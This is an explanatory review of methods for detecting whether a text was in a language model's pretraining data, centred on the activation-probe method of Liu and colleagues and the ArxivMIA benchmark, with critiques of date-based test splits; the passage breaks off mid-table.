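# Detecting pretraining data with activation probes: the method of Liu et al. (2024) and the ArxivMIA benchmark

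## Judging from a model's predictions whether it was trained on a text

Pretraining data detection means inferring from a language model whether a particular text was in the data it was trained on. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous general corpus, a stage called pretraining. Most of them do not disclose what was in that corpus, so outsiders have to infer from the model whether a given document was included. Researchers call this membership inference. A text that was in the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member.

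Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, proposed using a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute on the way to a prediction, to judge whether it was trained on a text. They also released ArxivMIA, a test set of 2,000 abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The methods they set out to beat use only the model's predictions.

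AI researchers care about this problem mostly because of benchmark contamination. If a benchmark's test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall rather than ability. Copyright holders also want to know whether models were trained on their work. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, used a detector to test GPT-3 on excerpts from 100 copyrighted books. For nearly 90 of the books, it flagged more than half the excerpts as likely training data. Privacy is another concern. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2 to output a real person's name, address and phone number.

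### Scores computed from token probabilities

Every method computes a score from a text and a model, then classifies the text as a member of the training data if the score falls on a given side of a threshold. The methods differ in the score they use and the access to the model needed to compute it. Grey-box access, which some papers call black-box access, means that the investigator can obtain the probability the model gave to each token, but not the model's internals. White-box access adds the weights, and with them the activations at every layer. The probe of Liu and colleagues needs white-box access, unlike the scores below.

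The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, showed that overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on fresh data, is enough to make membership inference possible. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and so ranks texts in the same order.

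A text can be easy to predict without having been in the training data. Carlini and colleagues generated large batches of text from GPT-2 and looked for memorised passages among the outputs with the lowest perplexity. Much of what they found was the numbers from 1 to 100, or one phrase repeated over and over. In the batch generated with the simplest sampling method, only 9% of the low-perplexity outputs they inspected were memorised. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this problem.

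Most of the other scores try to estimate how predictable the text would have been anyway, and correct for that. Carlini and colleagues introduced three such corrections:

- The zlib ratio divides the log of the perplexity by the size of the text after compression with zlib, an ordinary file compressor. Repetitive text compresses to almost nothing, so the ratio goes up and the text stops looking like a member.
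- The smaller-model ratio compares the target model's perplexity with that of a smaller model trained on the same data. The smaller model has less capacity to memorise, so if both models predict a text well, the text is probably just easy.
- The lowercase ratio compares the perplexity before and after putting the text in lower case. A memorised passage comes with its exact capitals, and removing them should hurt the prediction more than it would for ordinary prose.

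*Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's loss on a text with its loss on altered copies of that text. A second model makes these copies, called "neighbours", by swapping single words for plausible substitutes. Mattern and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used 100 neighbours for each text in their experiments. The Neighbor score is the loss of the original minus the average loss of the neighbours. The neighbours say nearly the same thing in nearly the same way, so they should be about as predictable as the original. If the original is much more predictable, the model probably trained on that exact wording.

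Shi, Ajith and colleagues proposed Min-K% Prob, a score that needs no comparison text or second model. It averages the log-probabilities of the k% least likely tokens in a text and treats a high average as evidence that the model was trained on the text. They chose k = 20 after a small sweep.

Suppose a text has ten tokens, with log-probabilities of -0.1, -0.3, -2.0, -0.2, -5.0, -0.4, -0.5, -3.0, -0.1 and -0.4. They sum to -12.0, so the loss is 1.2. The lowest 20% are the two tokens at -5.0 and -3.0, so the Min-20% score is their average, -4.0. A second text in which every token has a log-probability of -1.2 has the same loss, but its Min-20% score is -1.2, so Min-K% Prob ranks it as much more likely to have been in the training data.

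Most tokens in a sentence follow from grammar and context, and a good model predicts them whether or not the text was in its training data. A surname, a date or an unusual adjective does not follow from context, and training on the passage is one of the few things that would make it probable. Non-members should therefore contain more very unlikely tokens. The hypothesis is that those tokens hold the evidence of membership and the rest mostly add noise. This is reasonable, but a text about recent events also contains many names and terms to which an older model assigns low probability, for reasons unrelated to that particular text.

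*Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) first rescales each token's log-probability by the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities the model gives to its whole vocabulary at that position. A token then gets a high score if it was probable compared with the alternatives, even where the model spread its probability over many tokens.

### What counts as a good result

Researchers report two numbers, the AUC (area under the curve) and the true positive rate at 5% false positives. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, which some papers print as 50, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but an auditor who wants to accuse a company of training on a text has to pick one. The true positive rate at 5% false positives is the share of members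 caught when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of non-members, and guessing gives 5%.

A detector can have a reasonable AUC and still perform poorly. Ke and colleagues averaged results over five models on WikiMIA, a standard test set. Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.677 and detected 15.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate. The zlib ratio had a lower AUC, 0.661, but detected 18.2% of members at the same false positive rate. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, Min-K%++ would flag 157 members and 50 non-members, so it would miss 843 members and about a quarter of the texts it flagged would be non-members. Ke and colleagues propose a new score that subtracts a multiple of the model's average uncertainty from the loss, which increases the share of members detected to 22.0%.

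### WikiMIA and distribution shift

Testing any of these scores requires texts known to be in a model's training data (members) and texts known not to be (non-members), but for most models only the developer has this information. Shi, Ajith and colleagues built WikiMIA to solve this problem. They used 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members, since many models had trained on copies of Wikipedia, and 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members, since these were too recent to be in the training data of earlier models. They cut the texts to lengths of 32 to 256 words and made a paraphrased version. WikiMIA was the first temporal split, a test set whose members are old and whose non-members postdate the model's training data. Min-K% Prob averaged an AUC of 0.72 on it, against 0.67 for the loss.

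WikiMIA's labels are close to certain, but its members and non-members also differ in age. A difference in topic, wording or style between the two sets that is unrelated to training is a distribution shift, and it can produce a high AUC on its own. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *CheckMIABench*. If the same phrase is added to the start of every member, a method can separate the two sets almost perfectly by looking for that phrase, without using the model. Differences in date can have a similar but less obvious effect, and classifiers that see only the text separate WikiMIA's two sets very well.

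The GPT-3 book result has the same weakness. Shi, Ajith and colleagues chose their threshold by comparing 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with 50 books first published in 2023. That threshold may partly separate older books from newer ones.

### Results on matched texts

The obvious remedy is to draw members and non-members from the same source and period. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) did this with Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Members came from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. Across the whole corpus, the loss, zlib, Neighbor and Min-K% scores all had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.52 on the 12-billion-parameter model. They did clearly better only on code from GitHub, with AUCs of about 0.7.

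Duan and colleagues then kept the same models but replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards. On the largest model, the AUC of Min-K% Prob rose from 0.517 to 0.719, almost exactly its value on WikiMIA. They could not rebuild the WikiMIA experiment, so they did not attribute its whole result to dates, but this increase makes it hard to remain confident in that result.

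They also offered reasons why the matched result was so weak. Pretraining corpora are huge and developers usually go through them about once, so any single text has little influence on the model. Ordinary documents also share a lot of wording. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared somewhere in the training data, which makes it less clear what non-membership means.

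Those results date from 2024, and the models tested were already old. The most careful current test is a benchmark introduced in *OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026). It is built on OLMo 2, a model family whose full training data is public. Non-members come from the same sources as the training data, either from held-out portions or from material that the developers left out. Where the developers applied a quality cut-off, the benchmark takes non-members from just below it and members from just above. A candidate non-member is excluded if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occur in the training corpus. A search procedure then picks members whose word frequencies, lengths and (where known) dates match those of the non-members. Among the academic papers, the average dates of the two groups are one day apart. To check the matching, the researchers trained a blind classifier,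 which uses only the texts and no information from the model. Its average AUC was 0.50, the level expected by chance.

The table sets their results, averaged over four model sizes, beside the earlier ones.

| Score | WikiMIA, five models (Ke and colleagues) | The Pile, Pythia 12B (Duan and colleagues) | OLMo 2, all training stages (Shi, Xiang and colleagues) | OLMo 2, pretraining texts only (Shi, Xiang and colleagues) |
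|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib ratio | 0.661 | 0.515 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.676 | 0.521 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Loss | 0.645 | 0.513 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Lowercase ratio | 0.619 | – | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Neighbor | – | 0.511 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.677 | – | 0.56 | 0.51 |

In the all-stages column, zlib averages 0.68, which matches the best figure in the WikiMIA column. But the all-stages averages include later training stages, in which developers train the model on smaller and more carefully chosen data, and much of the data behind them comes from three sets of curated mathematics problems. The better methods averaged about 0.9 on two of those sets, but 0.50 on academic papers, the kind of text closest to arXiv abstracts. On pretraining texts alone, the best method in the table reaches 0.59, and Min-K%++, the most refined of them, falls from first place on WikiMIA to last.

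Shi, Xiang and colleagues also made a deliberately mismatched version, with members drawn at random. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the loss rose by 0.29 and that of the zlib ratio fell by 0.31. A distribution shift can therefore inflate some methods' scores, but it can also hide a signal or push a score below chance.

CheckMIABench, from July 2026, reports even weaker detection. Wang and colleagues take a copy of a model saved partway through training and use texts it was trained on before that point as members and texts used later in training as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differ only by chance. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and on the 7-billion-parameter version of the first OLMo, the loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++ scores were all between 0.49 and 0.51. Some of the gap between these results and the OLMo 2 pretraining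 figures may come from the 13-token filter. Duan and colleagues found that discarding non-members that overlap heavily with the training data makes detection easier, because the remaining ones are less like it. Matching word frequencies afterwards should undo part of that effect, but perhaps not all.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether the scores are too crude or a model's predictions reveal little about which texts it was trained on. For each attack they trained 128 reference models on different random subsets of the data, to see how the loss on a given text behaves when the text is in the training set and when it is not. No auditor could afford this for a commercial model. For models of up to a billion parameters trained on their data once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to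 0.699. When a small model was trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

A single pass over a text in training leaves a modest trace, though usually a larger one than the scores that take little compute can detect. But this attack also uses only the loss. In the OLMo 2 benchmark, investigators likewise cannot see the weights or activations, although a few of the tested methods fine-tune the model. Therefore, none of these figures is an upper limit on what could be detected from the activations.

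## The case for reading activations: how the probe of Liu et al. works

A model computes its token probabilities from its activations, so any trace of training that shows in the loss must also be in the activations, which may contain other traces as well. Liu and colleagues call loss and generated text superficial features of a model, and assume that a model represents the texts it saw in pretraining differently from those it did not see. If that difference lies in roughly the same direction for every text, a linear probe can detect it. A linear probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that learns to predict one property of the input from the activations.

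*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) lists earlier findings that linear probes can recover whether a statement is true and that models carry internal signals of whether they will answer correctly. Activations might also reveal whether a model is familiar with a text, but Braun points out that none of these findings shows that they do. And the probe uses only one vector from one layer, so it isn't guaranteed to detect pretraining data better than the loss does.

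### Building the probe

A classifier needs labelled examples, but the investigator does not know which texts were in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the model, training it a little further on texts they have chosen, so that they have examples known to be in its training data.

1. Collect texts that the model cannot have seen. These are either "real" texts published after the model's release or "synthetic" ones written by ChatGPT. For the synthetic texts, Liu and colleagues give ChatGPT five random examples from the benchmark and ask for new ones with a similar style and structure but different content. They use 100 texts for WikiMIA and 200 for ArxivMIA.
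2. Label a random half of the texts as members and the other half as non-members.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the target model on the member half only. All the texts go into one batch, and training lasts two epochs (passes over the data). The result is the proxy model. One batch means one update of the weights per epoch, so the proxy is only two updates away from the original.
4. Wrap every text from both halves in a template, "Here is a statement: [text] Is the above statement correct? Answer:", and run it through the proxy.
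5. Take the activation of the last token at one layer. In these models a token's activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the last one is the only one that can reflect the whole input.
6. Fit the probe to these activations and their labels.
7. To test a new text, wrap it in the same template, run it through the original model (not the proxy), and give the activation from the same layer to the probe.

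The probe itself is one line:

$$P_\theta(x) = \sigma(Wx), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the activation, *W* is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the activation, and σ turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. Liu et al. describe this score as the probability that the text is a member, but their printed decision rule labels a text a member when the score is *below* the threshold, which is backwards. The inequality may come from methods that use the loss as the score, where a low value does indicate membership. The error seems to be only in the write-up, because the AUC of 69.8 would have been 30.2 if the experiments had reversed the scores.

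The random labelling in step 2 is the best idea in the method because both halves come from the same source and period, so the texts under the two labels don't differ by date. A probe trained on WikiMIA's own labels could succeed by learning to tell articles about 2016 from articles about 2023. Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, later trained probes directly on benchmark labels, which removes the need for a proxy but gives up the protection against date differences.

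The safeguard covers only the labels, though. The probe's training texts are all recent or synthetic, while the members it must later detect are old. Old and new texts may well differ along the direction the probe learns, even though it wasn't trained to separate them. The probe also has 100 or 200 examples, while activations in the models tested contain between about 2,000 and 5,000 numbers. With so few examples for so many dimensions, a logistic regression can separate almost any labelling perfectly, including a meaningless one. The learned weights therefore reflect both the effect of fine-tuning on the member half and chance differences between the two halves.

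### Where the benchmark's labels come in

Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of each benchmark as a validation set and test on the rest. They choose the proxy's learning rate and the layer by how well the probe does on the validation set. For ArxivMIA, the validation set has 400 labelled texts, twice as many as the probe is trained on, and its members and non-members do differ in date.

The models have between 22 and 40 layers, and each combination of layer and learning rate gives a different probe. If some of those probes happen to separate old texts from new ones, the selection will favour them. Braun objects that Liu and colleagues report the chosen layer's result without correcting for the search. The final test uses different texts, so this is not ordinary overfitting, and the test AUC fairly measures how well the chosen probe separates the benchmark's two groups. But the search may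 have selected a probe that separates them by date. An auditor who did not know what a model was trained on would also have no labelled validation set to search with.

The choice of template raises a similar worry, because Liu and colleagues appear to have compared templates on the test texts. They tried nine ways of presenting the text on ArxivMIA, using TinyLLaMA, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The best one's AUC was 59.2, identical to their main result for that model with synthetic texts.

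An easy control would be to run the whole procedure without the fine-tuning step. The random labels would then mean nothing, so any AUC reliably above 50 would have to come from something other than memory. Liu and colleagues do not report such a run. Braun's protocol requires a related check, repeating the analysis with random labels.

### Results on WikiMIA and at low false positive rates

Liu and colleagues tested the probe on WikiMIA with Pythia-2.8B and OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and on ArxivMIA with TinyLLaMA and OpenLLaMA-13B. The table gives the WikiMIA AUCs (guessing scores 50) and the share of members caught at a 5% false positive rate on both benchmarks.

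| Score | WikiMIA AUC, Pythia | WikiMIA AUC, OPT | Members caught, WikiMIA, Pythia | Members caught, WikiMIA, OPT | Members caught, ArxivMIA, TinyLLaMA | Members caught, ArxivMIA, OpenLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, real texts | 69.8 | 68.1 | 16.7% | 15.4% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| Probe, synthetic texts | 69.4 | 66.2 | 19.6% | 10.5% | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Smaller-model ratio | 65.5 | 65.8 | 14.0% | 10.5% | – | 8.5% |
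| Lowercase ratio | 64.7 | 61.6 | 10.1% | 9.1% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Loss | 63.9 | 63.0 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| zlib ratio | 63.8 | 62.9 | 17.3% | 14.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Min-K% Prob | 62.7 | 63.2 | 16.9% | 15.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Neighbor | 62.1 | 58.5 | 14.0% | 13.4% | 6.5% | 7.3% |

With real training texts, the probe beats the best baseline by 4.3 points on Pythia and 2.3 on OPT. Liu and colleagues describe its performance as far superior with either kind of training text, but its lead on OPT with synthetic texts is 0.4 points. The WikiMIA test set has about 540 texts, so a single AUC near 70 has a sampling error of roughly two points. The lead on Pythia is therefore probably real, but the lead on OPT could easily be noise.

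The "real" training texts for WikiMIA are 100 of the benchmark's own non-members, which Liu and colleagues removed before testing, so no test text leaks into training. But the probe still learns from the same kind of text as the remaining non-members, and from nothing resembling the members.

At a 5% false positive rate, the probe detects the largest share of members on average, 11.8% with real texts and 11.4% with synthetic ones. The smaller-model ratio averages 11.0%, but over only three models, because TinyLLaMA has no smaller sibling. On those three, the probe with real texts averages 13.2%, so its lead over the ratio is somewhat larger than the published averages suggest. But the version with real texts does worse than both zlib and Min-K% on Pythia, the synthetic version does worse than most baselines on OPT, and the smaller-model ratio does better than both versions on OpenLLaMA.

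None of these rates would be much use to an auditor. At the 7.4% rate on OpenLLaMA, a probe given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members would flag 74 members and 50 non-members. It would miss the other 926 members, and about two in five of the texts it flagged would be non-members.

Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025) used the probe as a baseline for their own method in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*. Their WikiMIA figures match those of Liu and colleagues exactly. On ArxivMIA they got 53.2 for TinyLLaMA, where Liu and colleagues got 57.1 with real texts, and 59.0 for OpenLLaMA, where Liu and colleagues got 60.0. Both groups fine-tuned on 100 texts, so the four-point gap on the smaller model suggests that the result is sensitive to other details of the setup.

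### What the probe's performance depends on

Without a prompt template, the probe's AUC on ArxivMIA with TinyLLaMA is 54.3, about the same as the Neighbor score's 54.8. With the eight templates, it ranges from 57.0 to 59.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that a template helps the model concentrate on whether it has seen the text. But all eight ask whether the text is correct, real or true, not whether it is familiar. Braun objects that this prompts the model to evaluate the text, so the activation may reflect the model's judgement of the content. That would be especially damaging with benchmark questions, because contamination makes a model better at answering them, and the probe could end up measuring competence. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also object to the prompt, arguing that it simplifies the problem by narrowing the search space. Braun's objection is more specific and seems to me more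 serious.

Liu and colleagues tried training sets of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 synthetic texts, again on ArxivMIA with TinyLLaMA. Performance was best at 200 texts and then declined slightly, which they take as a sign that the method needs little data. The decline is odd, because a classifier with 2,000 weights should benefit from more examples. One possible reason is that all the member texts share a single batch, so adding texts dilutes each one's effect on the language model's weights. Tang and colleagues varied the number of texts between 200 and 500 and found the probe quite sensitive to it.

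Liu and colleagues found that the probe's AUC on ArxivMIA rose with model size across the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, while the Neighbor score hardly changed. This fits the idea that larger models memorise more. But when Tang and colleagues tested Pythia models on news articles, the probe's AUC peaked at 78 on the 410-million-parameter model and dropped to around 65 on models above 1.4 billion. Their non-members were news articles that they had machine-translated into French and back, so differences in wording, as well as membership, could have affected the scores. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that the probe improves with scale.

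**The domain.** Liu and colleagues also trained the probe on one benchmark's texts and tested it on the other, with TinyLLaMA.

| Probe's training texts | AUC on WikiMIA | AUC on ArxivMIA |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 74.3 | 51.8 |
| ArxivMIA | 73.2 | 57.1 |

Liu et al. read this as confirmation that ArxivMIA is harder. But a probe that had found a general direction for "seen in training" should transfer in both directions. The probe loses three quarters of its margin over guessing when it moves from Wikipedia to abstracts, but almost nothing when it moves from abstracts to Wikipedia, even though the academic abstracts it was trained on were randomly labelled. Perhaps it learned something more general from the abstracts, or perhaps WikiMIA's two groups differ so much that many directions separate them.

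LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Using it to make the proxy cuts TinyLLaMA's AUC on WikiMIA from 74.3 to 62.7. That still beats the best baseline, zlib at 56.7, and Liu and colleagues recommend considering LoRA when the training set is large. The original model and whatever it retained from pretraining are the same in both runs, so the drop of almost 12 points comes from the change in how the proxy is made.

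Liu and colleagues name two limitations. The probe needs new training texts for each domain, and the investigator has to train a proxy model as well as the probe, which takes computing power. They ran their experiments on two A100 graphics processors and tested no model above 13 billion parameters.

### Whether brief fine-tuning leaves the same trace as pretraining

The method depends on the assumption that a probe trained to detect how two updates on a small set of texts change a model's activations can also detect the effect of a single pass over a text, months earlier, among billions of others. Braun calls this assumption substantive and says that Liu and colleagues did not test it. In a sense every result they report tests it, because they always apply the probe to the original model. But the probe could succeed on a temporal split for other reasons, and it did little better than guessing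 on a model that its developers had deliberately contaminated, where the texts seen and not seen in training do not differ in date.

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues rightly make the related point that nothing guarantees the proxy and the original are functionally equivalent. Two updates may not change a model much, but that depends on the learning rate, which Liu and colleagues chose separately for each model and dataset. Liu and colleagues fine-tune only on texts they selected because the model had not seen them, and they run the test texts through the original model, which they never fine-tuned. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the results are biased because fine-tuning makes the model see samples from its pretraining data twice. They also note that the method handles only text, which is true but does not count against its results on text.

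Decent evidence suggests that fine-tuning and pretraining leave different traces. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the much stronger memorisation signal in fine-tuned models to smaller datasets and repeated passes. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes a model that took 5% of its pretraining data from a specialised domain. Pretraining repeated that text more than 33 times, yet the model later overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model trained on the same text for the first time. The proposed explanation is that general text in every batch keeps the model from memorising the specialised text, but the proxy's single batch contains no general text.

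Fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts can also shift a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 fine-tuned models with their originals and finds that the average activation difference on unrelated web text reveals what the fine-tuning was about. Mixing in pretraining data mostly removes this bias, and the paper warns against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for more broadly trained ones. Those models had much more fine-tuning than the proxy's two updates. A shift that is the same for every text would also do the probe limited harm, because it would raise or lower all the scores together and leave their ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. But it would matter to an auditor who set a threshold on the proxy and then used it on the original model.

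*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for manufactured labels. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on three collections of text, so they knew which texts were members, and trained a classifier to recognise them. The classifier reached an average AUC of 0.908 on fine-tuned models it had not been trained on, and did even better on three models with quite different architectures. So a detector trained on artificial members can transfer to other models. But most of the signal came from comparing the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. Pretraining has no useful "before" model, and the paper tested only fine-tuning data.

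Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, come closest to examining the assumption. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about people, one set after another, replacing the names with invented aliases so that pretraining could not help. Afterwards, the average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. Data the model had never seen fell at one end and the most recent data at the other. The line pointed in a similar direction across separate runs, so they suspect that this direction already existed in the pretrained model. The effect remained when they matched the sets on the model's confidence. These results support Liu and colleagues, since activations do seem to carry a linear signal of exposure that the output probabilities do not fully explain.

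The same experiments also suggest two ways the probe could go wrong. The first is that it may learn to detect only recently seen text. The proxy has only just been trained on its member texts, whereas the original model saw most of its pretraining data long before training ended. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that after four or more stages of training, the earliest set was indistinguishable from unseen data on the axis running from early to late training. A different axis, built to separate seen from unseen data, still distinguished them, but there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on the proxy to find that axis.

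The other problem is that a probe may detect that a model has learned about a subject without detecting that it was trained on a given text. In experiments with small models and artificial data, probes could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a model had learned about a person early or late. When two training stages covered the same people and the probe had to identify which stage contained a particular question, accuracy fell to about 60%. After further training on all the data mixed together, the signal for people survived at roughly 60 to 63%, but the signal for exact questions vanished. Pretraining also mixes its data, so the same may happen there. Knowledge of a subject and exposure to a text are easy to confuse on WikiMIA, because a model trained before 2023 will have been trained on many pages about a famous event of 2015, whether or not they included the Wikipedia article in the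 test, but on none about an event of 2023.

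## ArxivMIA and the objection that it measures when a text was written

Liu and colleagues built ArxivMIA as a harder test than WikiMIA, but they also split it by date. They drew the 1,000 member abstracts from the arXiv portion of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data Meta used to train its first LLaMA models. The 1,000 non-members were published from 2024 onwards. Each half has 400 abstracts in computer science and 600 in mathematics, and the average length is 143 tokens, compared with 32 for the WikiMIA excerpts they used. Because the benchmark suits models trained on RedPajama, they used it with TinyLLaMA and OpenLLaMA.

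Liu et al. give two main reasons for expecting ArxivMIA to be hard. Abstracts are rarer on the web than Wikipedia text, so a training corpus should contain fewer copies of each, and technical prose written for researchers should be harder to memorise. Both reasons are plausible. They also count the abstracts' greater length as a difficulty, which is odd because a longer text normally gives a detector more evidence.

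The AUCs are low for every method (guessing scores 50).

| Score | Both fields, TinyLLaMA | Both fields, OpenLLaMA | Computer science, TinyLLaMA | Computer science, OpenLLaMA | Mathematics, TinyLLaMA | Mathematics, OpenLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, synthetic texts | 59.2 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
| Probe, real texts | 57.1 | 60.0 | 63.7 | 67.2 | 56.1 | 56.9 |
| Smaller-model ratio | – | 55.9 | – | 54.9 | – | 56.7 |
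| Neighbor | 54.8 | 55.4 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| Lowercase ratio | 46.8 | 50.2 | 43.8 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 50.8 |
| Min-K% Prob | 45.5 | 49.2 | 45.0 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| Loss | 45.1 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| zlib ratio | 42.9 | 43.8 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 44.0 | 44.7 |

The probe scores highest in every column. It scores up to ten points higher in computer science than in mathematics, and Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematical writing is harder for models to memorise.

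### Scores below 50

Several of the weaker methods have AUCs well below 50, whereas they would score about 50 if the abstracts were merely hard to memorise. On TinyLLaMA, the loss scores 45.1 and zlib scores 42.9. Sampling error can't explain scores this low, because it is only about 1.4 points for an AUC on the test set of 1,600 texts.

A score that consistently ranks the two groups in the wrong order still separates them. If its sign were reversed, zlib would get 62.0 in computer science on TinyLLaMA and 57.1 over the whole benchmark. The probe also gets 57.1 over the whole benchmark on that model with real training texts.

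The published AUCs therefore imply that the newer abstracts are easier to predict than the older ones, even though the older ones are supposed to be in the training data. Memorization seems unlikely to explain this, since training on a text makes it easier to predict, so the abstracts themselves presumably differ. Perhaps many researchers were polishing their abstracts with chatbots by 2024, which made the prose easier for a language model to predict. The newer abstracts may also be longer. The zlib ratio divides by the compressed size of the text, which grows with length, so longer non-members would explain why its AUC falls further than that of the loss.

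A difference between the texts would also explain the gap between the fields. On TinyLLaMA, the probe scores about 14 points above 50 in computer science and 6 or 7 above in mathematics, while zlib scores 12 points below 50 in computer science and 6 below in mathematics. If computer science abstracts changed more between the two periods than mathematics abstracts did, both methods would separate the two periods more strongly in computer science, each in its own direction. Mathematics being harder to memorise would not by itself explain why zlib scores further below 50 in computer science.

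The Neighbor score and the smaller-model ratio stay above 50. Both compare the text with a baseline that the text's predictability should affect about equally, so they may be detecting a weak effect of training despite the shift.

### A classifier that never sees the model

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, measured such differences directly with a blind classifier, a random forest (a collection of small decision trees) whose only inputs are counts of the words in each text. For each benchmark, they trained it on 80% of the texts, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of five runs.

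On ArxivMIA, the blind classifier had an AUC of 0.596, with a standard deviation of 0.037. This is about the same as the probe's score of 0.57 to 0.60, even though the classifier has no access to any language model. The words most useful to the classifier included "training", "github" and "mathbb", a typesetting command for letters such as ℝ. Meeus and colleagues interpret this as a change of topic, with recent papers using "training" and "github" more often. The two halves of ArxivMIA have the same mix of fields, so the classifier can't simply be separating computer science papers from mathematics papers.

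On WikiMIA the blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.988, and its most useful words were the years "2014", "2022" and "2023". The probe's best AUC there was 0.743, on TinyLLaMA. Meeus and colleagues add that counting words is crude, so the classifier's scores are probably a lower bound on how well the texts alone can separate the groups.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found the problem in eight evaluation sets, including WikiMIA but not ArxivMIA. On each set, a method that ignored the model beat the best published attack. Even a one-month gap leaves differences in the text. In their data, arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and the ICCV computer vision conference had its submission deadline then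 too. RedPajama's arXiv papers stop before March 2023, so the gap in ArxivMIA is at least ten months, and much longer for most of the members.

Narrowing the gap in dates between members and non-members helps. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February 2023, just inside OpenLLaMA's training data, with papers from March. The blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.534, and the membership methods they tried did little better than guessing. Abstracts from those two months would make a fairer version of ArxivMIA for the same models.

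### What can be said for the probe

The probe has a better defence than most methods that face this objection. Meeus and colleagues themselves point out that abstracts rarely contain dates, and 0.596 is the lowest blind AUC among the existing date-split benchmarks they examined. Their figure covers both fields together, so it doesn't show how a blind classifier would compare with the probe's 67.3 in computer science.

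More importantly, the blind classifier was trained on about 1,600 of ArxivMIA's own labels. The probe was trained on recent or synthetic texts with random labels, so it could not have learned that "github" marks a non-member. Equal AUCs would therefore not show that the two methods use the same cues. The probe also can't be measuring only how predictable a text is, because its AUC on this benchmark would then be below 50, as it is for the loss.

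This shows that the probe could be detecting training data. But Liu and colleagues used 400 of the benchmark's labels to choose the layer and learning rate, and the reversed zlib ratio separates the two groups without any training. A method can respond to a difference in the texts' age without being trained to. To show that the probe detects training, its users would need to show that it can separate texts that a blind classifier cannot.

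Meeus and colleagues ran a test of that kind. An earlier project had inserted artificial "trap" sequences into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, repeating them 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Sequences from the same generator that were never inserted served as non-members, so the two groups differed only by chance. The blind classifier's AUC was 0.543, within about one standard deviation of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

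| Method | Repeated 10 times | Repeated 100 times | Repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to another model (LLaMA-2) | 0.542 | 0.617 | 0.704 |
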